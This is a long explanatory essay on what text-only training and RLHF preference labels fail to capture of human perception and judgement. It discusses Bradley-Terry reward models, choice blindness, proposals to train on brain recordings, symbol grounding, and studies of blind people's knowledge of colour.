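# What text-only supervision misses of human perception and evaluation in language models

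## What a text label keeps of a person's judgement

Large language models first learn to predict the next word in very large collections of writing. Developers then train them on example answers and on people's choices between alternative answers, so that they reply to a question instead of only continuing the text. Text-only supervision means training a model this way on written text, including descriptions of images or sounds, and on recorded choices between texts, with no direct record of what the people who wrote or chose those texts perceived or felt.

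Researchers disagree about whether it matters that text labels leave out part of a person's judgement. Donoso (2026), who works for a neurotechnology company, calls text a "filtered projection" of what goes on in human brains in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* and proposes adding brain recordings to the training data. Others argue that text already contains enough information about people, that the problem is the form of the labels, or that machines should not copy involuntary reactions at all.

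### Where text supervises a model

Text enters training at three points, the largest of which is the training corpus of books, web pages, code and transcripts. Someone who writes that the soup was too salty has tasted it, disliked it and chosen words to say so, but the corpus contains only the words.

Written descriptions attached to images or sounds are another kind of text label. A multimodal model trains on images, sound or video as well as text, so it receives the photograph itself, but the photograph comes from a camera. Donoso calls such data "device-generated" and separates it from "human-generated" data, which includes captions and labels as well as text, speech and code. Even in a multimodal model, then, the viewer's contribution usually arrives as words, and what the viewer noticed first or found ugly is recorded only if it is in the caption.

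Preference labels, the last type, record which of two outputs a person chose. When both outputs are texts, the model receives the same words the annotator read, so the label loses fairly little of what the annotator perceived. What it loses is mostly information about how the annotator evaluated the texts. With captions, the loss is often mostly perceptual, because a short description leaves out most of what was visible.

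### From reading to clicking

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes a pair of answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Answer A is warm and suggests one practice run and then some rest. Answer B tells the user to stop overthinking it. Two imaginary annotators, Mara and Tom, must choose the better answer.

Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, divide a value-based choice into five processes. The chooser first represents the problem, including the options, the surroundings and internal states such as hunger. They then assign a value to each option, select one, measure how good the outcome was, and use that to choose better next time. Perception belongs to the start of this sequence, where a person forms a representation of what they see, hear, touch, taste or smell. Evaluative cognition is the set of processes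 by which a person assigns value to something, including felt emotion, confidence, effort and the weighing of alternatives.

The steps listed above may overlap. Rangel and colleagues warn that nobody knew whether valuation has to finish before selection begins or whether the brain does both at once. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, a study of choices between juices, adds some steps in between. The chooser recalls what they already know about the options and, when the offers come one after the other, has to remember the value of the first until the second appears. Bias or noise can enter at any of these stages. An annotator who reads A and then B has to remember how good A seemed while reading B, much as the juice chooser does.

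Annotation also ends before the outcome is known, so Mara and Tom will never find out how the presentation went. They did not write the prompt either, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that a labeler's reading of a prompt may differ from what the user intended.

Suppose Mara and Tom each compare the same two answers, A and B, to a prompt. Mara likes A and confidently chooses it within seconds. Tom reads both answers twice. He finds A kind but a little padded, remembers a blunt friend who once helped him, and moves the pointer to B and back before choosing A after two minutes. Their choices are recorded as identical entries, each containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, which is the usual format for such data according to *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues,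 2024).

Real datasets sometimes hold slightly more. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, report that timestamps are often available and rater identities only sometimes. The annotator's state, time on task, breaks, workload and the material seen beforehand are usually missing. A run of timestamps from one annotator might give a rough duration for each judgement, but only if the dataset also identifies the raters and the annotator took no breaks between judgements.

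Several instruments could have distinguished Mara from Tom. They record implicit signals, meaning measurements taken while a person judges, other than their stated answer. The instruments vary widely in cost and precision.

- A timer gives the seconds from the appearance of the answers to the click.
- An eye tracker follows where the eyes rest and jump, and so how long a reader spends on each word.
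- EEG (electroencephalography) picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.
- fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) sends light through the skull to follow blood oxygen near the brain's surface.
- fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) follows blood flow and oxygen across the whole brain while the person lies still in a scanner.

None of them would show why Tom hesitated. The answers may have seemed nearly equal to him, he may read slowly, or he may have had no view and made one up because the form required it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, take the last possibility seriously, citing sixty years of behavioural research in which people give answers without holding an opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. They also accept that many comparisons, especially between a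 clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, probably rest on stable preferences.

### What training does with the label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such entries to change the model's behaviour. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues describe, is a good example of the steps.

1. Labelers wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
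2. Labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
3. The language model then produced answers to some 31,000 further prompts, without any human labels, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it so that its answers scored higher. A penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1 limited how hard it could chase the score.

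Step 2 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have had since 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A one-point lead for A gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each time someone chose A, the procedure raises rA and lowers rB by an amount that depends only on the current scores, so Mara's click and Tom's have the same effect.

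Only the difference between the scores appears in the formula, so adding ten points to both answers leaves every predicted choice the same. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. For the same reason, a comparison cannot show whether the annotator thought both answers were excellent or both were dreadful. A single comparison also cannot show how strongly the annotator preferred the winner.

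*Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices*, a review of memory and decision making, notes that researchers for decades treated subjective value as something they could not observe and had to infer from behaviour, such as people's choices. In a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), statisticians similarly describe the human feedback used in RLHF as "partial observations" of an underlying utility function.

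These observations were useful for training, even if they were partial. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. In a test with five groups of labelers, the reward model correctly predicted the choices of a group it had not trained on 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which the training labelers agreed with one another. This test measured only how well the model predicted which answer people picked.

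*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Training makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to a fixed reference copy of the model. The method uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, with the change in an answer's log probability as the reward, so it starts from the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

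Lambert places RLHF within a wider post-training stage, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the latter, an automatic check (of a mathematical result, say) supplies the score, and nobody judges the individual answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that production teams usually keep revising the preference data, policies and reward models rather than running the pipeline once. Some teams also have another language model compare the answers, which is cheaper but may import that model's biases. A person's judgement then reaches the final system through one more intermediary.

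### Four things "missing" can mean

People who say that something is missing from a language model can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The information may never have entered the data. Tom's two minutes are an example, provided that nothing else in the file varies with them. If annotators tend to hesitate over answers of similar quality, a model could learn to predict hesitation from the answers alone, so less is lost even though the column for it is empty. If the records contain no such trace, more training on them cannot help, and somebody has to measure something new.

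In other cases, the information is in the data but the model did not learn it. MultiPref, a preference dataset with four annotations for each comparison, records how long annotators took and whether they called their preference clear or slight. Standard Bradley-Terry training uses neither. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that can use both. Here the training objective needs to change, and better instruments would add nothing until it does.

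A model may also have learned something that it does not use by default. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could summarise code and answer questions about it, but needed careful prompting and did not usually follow plain instructions to do so. InstructGPT did follow them, though its fine-tuning data contained very few examples of these tasks. A wrong answer on a simple question-and-answer test may therefore reflect how the model tends to respond rather than a gap in its knowledge. Different prompts or a little fine-tuning would show which it is.

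The hardest case is information that is present but that nobody can separate from something else. The annotation times in MultiPref are a mild instance. Kaufmann and colleagues found them a poor guide to strength of preference, and suspect this is because the times also included filling in categories and justifications. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a more serious instance. If a tired or distressed annotator rewards different answers from a rested one, each click follows the Bradley-Terry formula for the annotator's state at the time, and the reward model fits the average over all those states. Random variation around a stable preference averages out as labels accumulate, but steady strain across a workforce shifts the average itself, and collecting more labels from the same workforce will not correct it. This is still a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and no one has shown the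 effect in a deployed model.

Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from two datasets of human feedback. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They also mention a difference between annotators that consistency checks can't detect. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their own reading consistently. To distinguish these readings, researchers would need a different study design, such as asking several questions about each quality or interviewing annotators about what they took the word to mean.

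### Competence and likeness

A model can be good at a task without judging as people do. Competence is how well it meets a standard of correctness or quality, while likeness is how closely its judgements resemble human ones, including people's errors, hesitations and disagreements.

Rafailov and colleagues give two examples of human error that developers want a model to know about but not imitate. A coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, without making them as often as people do. A model should also know about a misconception that half of all people believe, without asserting it in half of its answers. Much of post-training pushes models in this direction. Donoso remarks that general-purpose models seem to simulate an "idealized form of human cognition", with vast knowledge and a helpful manner, that no actual person has.

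Anyone claiming that text-only supervision falls short needs to specify whether the shortfall is in how well models solve problems or in how closely their judgement resembles people's. Evidence that a model solves problems well does little to show that it weighs options as people do, and a model with un-human habits of judgement may still serve its users well. A model can even do well on one measure and badly on the other with the same data. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed on roughly 27% of comparisons, and a model that always picked the majority's answer would score well on accuracy while reproducing none of that disagreement.

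## The case that text leaves perception and evaluation out

Donoso's argument, first published in January 2026, rests on three quantities. B(t) is a person's brain activity over time. A(t) is what the person observably does, such as speaking, writing or clicking. B*(t) is the part of the brain activity that a scanner or electrodes record. Because voluntary actions originate in the brain, he treats A(t) as a projection of B(t), as a shadow is a projection of a solid object. B*(t) is a separate approximation of B(t).

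Donoso supports this with a thought experiment. Researchers can already decode some imagined, attempted and inner speech from neural signals. With unlimited recordings, they could in principle reconstruct every sentence in a model's training corpus, up to the precision of the decoding. Donoso does not recommend this, since scans cost much more than text. He is interested in the brain activity that precedes the sentence. When someone picks their next word, activity in the ventral striatum (a deep brain structure associated with predicting reward) might show how rewarding the word seemed. Activity in regions of the prefrontal cortex might show how confident the person was and which alternatives they were still considering. The finished sentence shows none of this directly. His central hypothesis is that B*(t) contains elements of B(t) that are absent from A(t), and that training models on these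 elements as well as on text would improve them.

Donoso works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies in Lausanne, and its field would benefit if AI developers began collecting brain data. His paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments.

### Two weaknesses and their suspected causes

Donoso sorts the weaknesses of current models into four levels. At the perception level, models build fragile representations of their inputs, and small perturbations or unfamiliar settings mislead them more easily than they mislead people. He suspects this is because labels such as captions capture only surface regularities, so a model can get by with a superficial solution, such as recognising cows by the grass they stand on. At the valuation level, models represent human values imperfectly and can go wrong in new or ambiguous situations. He suspects this is because ratings capture only part of how a person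 valued an answer. The other two levels are execution, which concerns reasoning and planning, and integration, which concerns forming coherent concepts.

He offers each of these only as a possible explanation. Some of the fragility he links to perception may instead come from too little variety in the training images. Developers already reduce it by training on deliberately altered images, which add no new information about the viewer.

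Donoso also changes the meaning of "valuation" partway through the argument. For a model, Donoso defines it as the ability to represent and align with human values, but for the brain it covers reward, confidence, effort and other processes, some of them automatic. A flattering answer might produce a strong reward signal in someone who disapproves of flattery. That signal would be part of their evaluative cognition, but calling it one of their values would require a further argument.

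*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) makes a related case by comparison with process supervision, which gives a model feedback on its intermediate steps as well as its final answer. Process supervision has improved models' mathematical reasoning. Brain data might similarly supply the intermediate steps of a human decision, whereas a preference label records only the result.

### Symbols, dictionaries and an octopus

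The worry that words alone leave something out is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. An adult who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers do, by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world. Someone with no first language would go from one meaningless string to the next without learning what any of them meant. Harnad thought a purely symbolic computer program was in the same position as this second learner.

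Harnad's remedy was grounding, the connection of a word's meaning to experience of what it refers to. A learner first forms what he calls iconic representations, internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, which let the learner compare one horse with another. From these the learner extracts a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to it. The learner can then acquire new words from language alone, through descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". For example, a child who has seen horses and knows what "young" means can learn "foal" from a sentence. So even on Harnad's account, a learner can get a great deal from text, provided that something else has grounded the elementary words.

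Harnad's argument may not apply to language models. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, he aimed it at symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He regarded neural networks as a promising way to learn the sensory features. A text-only language model is a neural network, but it receives only symbols, so it doesn't fit neatly into either part of his scheme. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the argument anyway, reasoning that text is as ungrounded as any other set of symbols.

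Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a version of this argument about language models in 2020, using a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply because it doesn't know what the words refer to. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey, which usually concern things outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

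The octopus story contains a prediction and a definition. A current chatbot would give the islander reasonable advice about bears and sticks because many people have written about both, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. This weakens the prediction but not the definition, since no performance could count against the definition. The prediction is the useful part for anyone trying to reproduce human judgement, but it now needs a harder example: a judgement that depends on experience and that people have not described well enough in writing.

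### The look and sound of words

Text-only supervision can also hide the physical form of language. *A blind spot for large language models* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2023) calls this "supradiegetic" information, meaning the shapes of letters and the sounds of syllables. A person who types "cat" sees three letters, but the model receives a number standing for a token, a chunk of text from a fixed vocabulary, and learns mainly from which tokens occur near each other. The paper connects this with ChatGPT's trouble at the time with palindromes and Sumerian cuneiform. ChatGPT's descriptions of cuneiform signs often plainly did not match them.

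*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) tests this idea with ten tasks. In each, a model sees up to 50 examples sorted into two groups by an unstated rule and must sort 200 more. In one task, every item in group A ends with a punctuation mark, and in another, the words in group A rhyme. Guessing would score 50%. Six language-only models averaged between 44.8% and 60.4%. Giving them more examples barely changed their scores, and asking them to reason step by step generally lowered the scores. GPT-4, which had some training on images, at first scored over 80%. Lee and Lim could not reproduce that a few weeks later, though the newer GPT-4o performed similarly, and they could not explain why.

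These results are weaker evidence about text than they seem. Nine of the ten tasks concern features of the written text, such as capital letters, hyphens and repeated words, and a short program could solve them from the text alone. The text contained the information, but the models failed to extract it, perhaps because the text was converted into tokens. Only the rhyming task depends on sound, and Claude 2, the best of the six models, scored 77.5% on it, its highest score on any task. Lee and Lim published these results in 2024, and developers have released many stronger models since.

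### The reasons people give

More seriously, people may be unable to write down why they judged as they did. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences they believed they had perceived, as Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*.

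Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 by changing what people believed they had chosen. Participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but for three pairs used a card trick to hand them the rejected face instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later study of the effect, 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time and 70% were still undetected at the end of the experiment. This failure to notice the swap is called choice blindness. Some participants justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

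Other researchers have since found choice blindness beyond faces, and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version in which shoppers tasted two jams or teas, then explained their preference while tasting the one they had turned down. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that earlier studies compared the reasons people gave for swapped and genuine choices and found no significant difference in certainty, specificity or emotional tone. The effect is weaker where people hold firm views. In a study of moral and political attitudes that Wu cites, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

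Wu also tried the procedure on preference labelling. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then justified each choice on a separate page. On four trials each, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their choice. They detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant compared two answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one that explained a link with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its specific and accurate information.

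In this experiment the swap happened after the click, so an ordinary annotation platform would already have stored the annotator's actual choice. The study therefore casts more doubt on written reasons than on choices. This is still a problem for text-only supervision, because asking annotators to explain themselves is the most natural way to recover what a click leaves out. If they invent the explanation afterwards, the added text doesn't improve the record of why they chose as they did.

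Wu concludes more broadly that the way researchers ask for a preference partly creates it. The study's direct evidence that labels are unstable is weaker. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between the dataset's own researchers and annotators.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to doubt the standard reading of choice blindness. It reports two computer versions of the experiment, with 64 participants in total, that measured pupil size, since pupils widen with surprise and arousal. Eight of the 30 trials contained a swap, and the picture stayed on screen for five seconds before participants had to explain their choice. Their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported anything. The results also depended strongly on how different the two pictures were.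 Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice the swap but hesitate to mention it.

Some of their comparisons rest on few people. In the first experiment, only 11 participants supplied data for the unreported swaps. But there is a similar hint in Wu's study, where some people who did not object still wrote reasons that fitted their original answer.

If people know what they chose but don't say so, their self-knowledge is better than the earlier studies implied, and a direct question might have been enough to reveal it. That would weaken Donoso's argument. But their pupils responded to something their spoken answers left out, and his argument depends on that kind of discrepancy.

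### What information theory adds

Information theory gives the argument a more exact form. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, in bits. Let V be the value a person places on an answer, B their brain activity, A their action and L the recorded label. Suppose that each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

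I(V;L) ≤ I(V;A) ≤ I(V;B)

Each step can lose information about the value but cannot add any. Later processing of the label cannot add any either, so no training algorithm can use a label to recover a distinction lost in the click. The same applies to a caption, where the chain runs from what the viewer perceived to the words they wrote.

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely beforehand and the person always clicks the answer they value more. Most clicks carry less. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person who values one answer one point above the other clicks it 73% of the time. A click then gives only about 0.16 bits of information about which answer they favour, if both were equally likely to be the favourite beforehand.

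These arguments show that a loss is possible, but they don't measure it. If we only need to know which of two answers a person prefers, and they click that answer, the label contains everything we need. There may also be little to lose in some cases, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn, some annotators answer without holding any view. A brain recording cannot recover a preference that never existed, although it might help identify the cases where there was no preference.

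The one-bit limit applies to a single label, but developers train on many thousands. If 730 of 1,000 similar people choose answer A, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a gap of about one point between the two answers' scores, even though each click shows only which answer someone preferred. Similarly, no participant in the stocking experiment could report the effect of position, and no single choice revealed it, but Nisbett and Wilson found it by counting choices, without any recording equipment.

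Counting votes also has limits. The same 730 votes could come from a thousand people who mildly prefer A, or from 730 who love it and 270 who hate it. Asking the same people several times would help distinguish these cases. No number of labels would reveal a hesitation or feeling that didn't affect anyone's choices.

### When a recording holds less than an answer

Donoso's hypothesis concerns the recording, B*, and the theorem gives it much less support. The recording is a separate product of brain activity, so I(V;B*) cannot exceed I(V;B) either. But the inequality does not show that the recording carries more information about V than the action does. Donoso's diagram shows B* and A as overlapping sets, with some actions that nobody could decode from the recordings. His claim that recordings give access to a space that "vastly exceeds" observable behaviour is a separate empirical one, and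 the diagram does not support it.

The amount of data is a poor guide here. Donoso (2026), in *Human brain data*, puts the text of the indexed web at about 2,000 terabytes. He compares this with a 200-terabyte storage system at one public archive of brain recordings and perhaps 100 terabytes of MRI data at another, and suggests that the total amounts of text and brain data may not be substantially different. He also warns that bytes of text and brain data are not directly comparable. That warning matters more than the comparison because many bytes in a brain scan describe anatomy or noise.

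Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's stated choice matches their actual preference 95% of the time, while a classifier reading their EEG identifies it 60% of the time. If the two options were equally likely beforehand, the answer carries about 0.71 bits of information about the preference and the EEG about 0.03. One answer then gives more information than twenty such recordings. The cheaper instruments also miss some of the brain regions Donoso most wants to observe. EEG mainly picks up activity in the cortex, and the ventral striatum lies beneath it. fMRI measures activity in both, but slowly.

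A weak recording could still be useful if it contained information that the label lacks. I(V;B*|L) measures how much information the recording adds about the value once the label is known. It can't be negative, but it may be close to zero. A recording that reveals only which button the person was about to press adds nothing, however impressive the decoding, because the click already provides that information.

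Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, work out what this means for training in a simplified mathematical model. A learner has to predict a target from an input, using ordinary labelled examples and noisy recordings of a brain responding to similar inputs. The recordings are available only during training. They define an exchange rate ρ by

error(n_B, n_T) = error(0, n_T + ρ·n_B)

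where n_B is the number of brain samples and n_T the number of labelled ones. If ρ is below 1, the recordings are worth less than an equal number of extra labels. Depending on the noise and on how well the recorded activity matches the task, ρ can fall on either side of 1. It declines as recordings accumulate.

With very large amounts of both kinds of data, the recordings taken together are worth a fixed number of labels:

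σ²(d − k)² / (d·m²)

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, d is the number of input dimensions, and k is the number of those dimensions that the recorded activity responds to. m measures how much of the task depends on features missing from the recordings. With 100 dimensions, 10 of them recorded, and σ² equal to 1, the recordings are worth 32,400 labels if m is 0.05 and 324 if m is 0.5. In both cases, the proportion saved falls towards zero as the number of labels grows.

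Lewis and colleagues do not claim that real brains or tasks are as simple as their model. It assumes linear relationships and normally distributed noise, and a person's reaction to a chatbot's answer surely has neither. But the model shows why the usefulness of a brain recording doesn't depend only on how much brain activity the label leaves out. The lasting benefit in the model comes from the input features that the brain ignores, because the learner can then learn to ignore them too.

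Donoso starts from a similar premise, that brain data is useful when it becomes cheaper than behavioural data or when behaviour cannot reveal the information at all. His proposed training objective, which adds a brain-derived value signal to the usual reward, depends mostly on the second case.

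## The case that text carries enough

Brain recordings are worth their cost only if cheaper records of behaviour leave out something that matters. Defenders of text reply that writing, in the quantities developers now collect, leaves out very little. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) traces one version of this view to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In 2023 he suggested that text might make other kinds of data redundant, because the part of the world relevant to humans shows up in language. Koepke and colleagues think the evidence for this is much weaker than its supporters assume.

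### Words as a record of what people perceive

The people who wrote the training corpus could see, hear and taste, and what they perceived affected which words they put together. Someone describing a sunset writes "red" and "orange" in the same sentence because both colours were in the sky. Given enough sentences, a learner that has never seen anything could infer the order of the colours from the words.

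Here is a small example with invented counts. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 passages, and the words red, orange, yellow and green each appear in 200 of them. If writers scattered the words at random, any two would share about four passages. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words actually occur together with that chance rate:

PMI(a,b) = log₂[P(a,b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

| Pairs | Passages shared by each pair | PMI |
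|---|---|---|
| red–orange, orange–yellow, yellow–green | 32 | 3 |
| red–yellow, orange–green | 8 | 1 |
| red–green | 2 | −1 |

If we place the four words along a line so that pairs with a higher PMI sit closer together, the only order that works, apart from its mirror image, is red, orange, yellow, green. This is their order in the rainbow, which the learner has never seen.

Real text is messier, since "red" appears near "green" in descriptions of traffic lights and Christmas decorations, but language models use far more context than counts of word pairs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reproduced an earlier finding that distances between colours in text-trained models closely match the distances people perceive. They then counted which colours occur together in photographs and recovered roughly the same layout. In *Large language models predict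 human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) treat what such models recover as a lower bound on the perceptual information in language, since a better learner might extract more.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) offers a good reply by comparing language to a shared codebook, in which each word is an index and listeners supply the content from their own experience. Text therefore shows how the entries relate to one another, but not the content each listener supplies. The relations are enough to answer a question such as whether orange is closer to red than to green.

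Text is less useful where people mean different things by the same word. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others shared their own version. If two people picture penguins differently, both still write "penguin". A model may learn the usual meaning very well and still have little information for predicting how either of them would judge a particular bird.

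### What blind people know about appearance

People blind from birth offer a test of how much language can teach about appearance. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 such people with two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted participants organised the animals in similar ways overall, according to *Elephant or hippo* (2019), a news item from the Association of Optometrists.

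*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* recounts that blind and sighted people both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only sighted people ranked a bear above a cow. Xie and Alanwar describe colour as the dimension that blind people learn least well from language.

People may seldom mention the colour of an animal that everyone around them can see, which would explain this result even though colour should be the easiest property to pass on in words. In *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, a published response to the study, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue that the way sighted people talk does not help blind people learn typical animal colours.

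Blind people seem to work out much of what they know instead of memorising descriptions. In a university release carried by Medical Xpress (2019), researchers said that blind people "infer animal appearance from linguistic communication". Someone who knows that an animal is a land mammal can guess that it has legs. A language model could make the same inference, so a fact may be available from text even if nobody wrote it down.

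Later studies found a similar mixture of shared and missing knowledge. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. In 2021 Kim, Bedny and others described invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and asked blind and sighted people how likely another one was to be the same colour. Both groups gave the same judgements, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*. The participants could not have memorised the answers, because the objects did not exist.

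The differences tend to appear in fine detail and in what people do with their knowledge:

- In an earlier study that *Haptic Compensation* describes, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but they did not use colour when sorting them into groups.
- Blind and sighted people differed more over how similar two birds or two mammals are than over how similar two places are. Their judgements of birds, such as a crow and a dove, were the least correlated, according to *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*.
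- Blind participants listed fewer perceptual features for animals in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted*, a preregistered study.
- People blind from an early age also think that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do, as Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found.

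The fruit result matters most for judgement. Someone can know that lemons are yellow without colour affecting how they group fruit. A test of that knowledge alone would not show whether colour affects the grouping.

There is also some evidence about evaluation. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that colour-blind people link colours to emotions much as people with full colour vision do. The paper suggests that language and knowledge may produce these links. But participants reported which emotions go with a colour, not whether they felt them, and people with red-green colour blindness still see some colours.

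The best objection to the analogy with blind people is that they lack one sense, while a text-only model lacks all of them. Blind people have handled objects and know from their own bodies what legs and size are. Like Harnad's child learning "foal", they have other experience to ground the elementary words. They can also ask questions. But a model reads far more. Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person takes in 30 to 400 million words by the age of 20, and that a large model's training data is a thousand to a hundred thousand times larger. Studies of blind people show that language can make up for a good deal of missing vision, but they can't show how much it could make up for if every sense were missing.

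### Meaning and reference without senses

Bender and Koller's octopus could not connect words to things, but Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill deny that it needed to. On their view, as Xie and Alanwar summarise it, meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, an idea that philosophers call conceptual-role semantics. For example, nobody has seen a unicorn, yet people understand the word through its links to horses, horns and legends. If enough of meaning works this way, a model trained on text can capture important parts of it.

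In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept that reference matters but argue that language models can achieve it without a body or a camera. They draw on theories in which reference depends on causal history. Roughly, an internal state refers to a thing if it carries information about that thing and the system has kept the state because it does. Suppose labelers reward true answers about Paris, and training strengthens the internal states that help produce them. Those states then have the function of tracking Paris, and they are connected to the city through the labelers, who know about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think models trained on human feedback have an especially good claim to refer.

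However, labelers reward what seems true to them, so the states might instead track what labelers believe or like to read. Learning meaning from text alone also faces a formal objection. William Merrill and colleagues showed that a learner can use assertions in text to emulate meaning in languages where an expression has the same value wherever it appears. If the value can change with context, as it does for "I" or "here", emulation can become impossible to compute. This result is about what can be guaranteed for whole classes of languages, so a model could still do well on most ordinary English.

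Settling this dispute about meaning would do little to show whether text is enough to reproduce human judgement. Hilary Putnam observed that a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech still uses "elm" correctly, because the community has experts who can. A model might likewise refer to elms but be no help in identifying one. And a system that grasps no meaning in Bender and Koller's sense could accurately predict which of two trees people would find more beautiful.

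### Do images and text lead to the same place?

Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall.

Their theoretical argument uses the same PMI as the colour example. If photographs and sentences are both one-to-one recodings of the same events, two events will occur together as often in the photographs as in the sentences. A learner whose similarities match PMI will therefore learn the same similarities from images as from text. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions lose information, and doubt that language can convey the experience of a total solar eclipse. In such cases they expect the two representations to agree only as far as the shared information allows.

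To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, a vision model found the ten most similar images, and a language model found the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score was the proportion of image-caption pairs that the two lists shared. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

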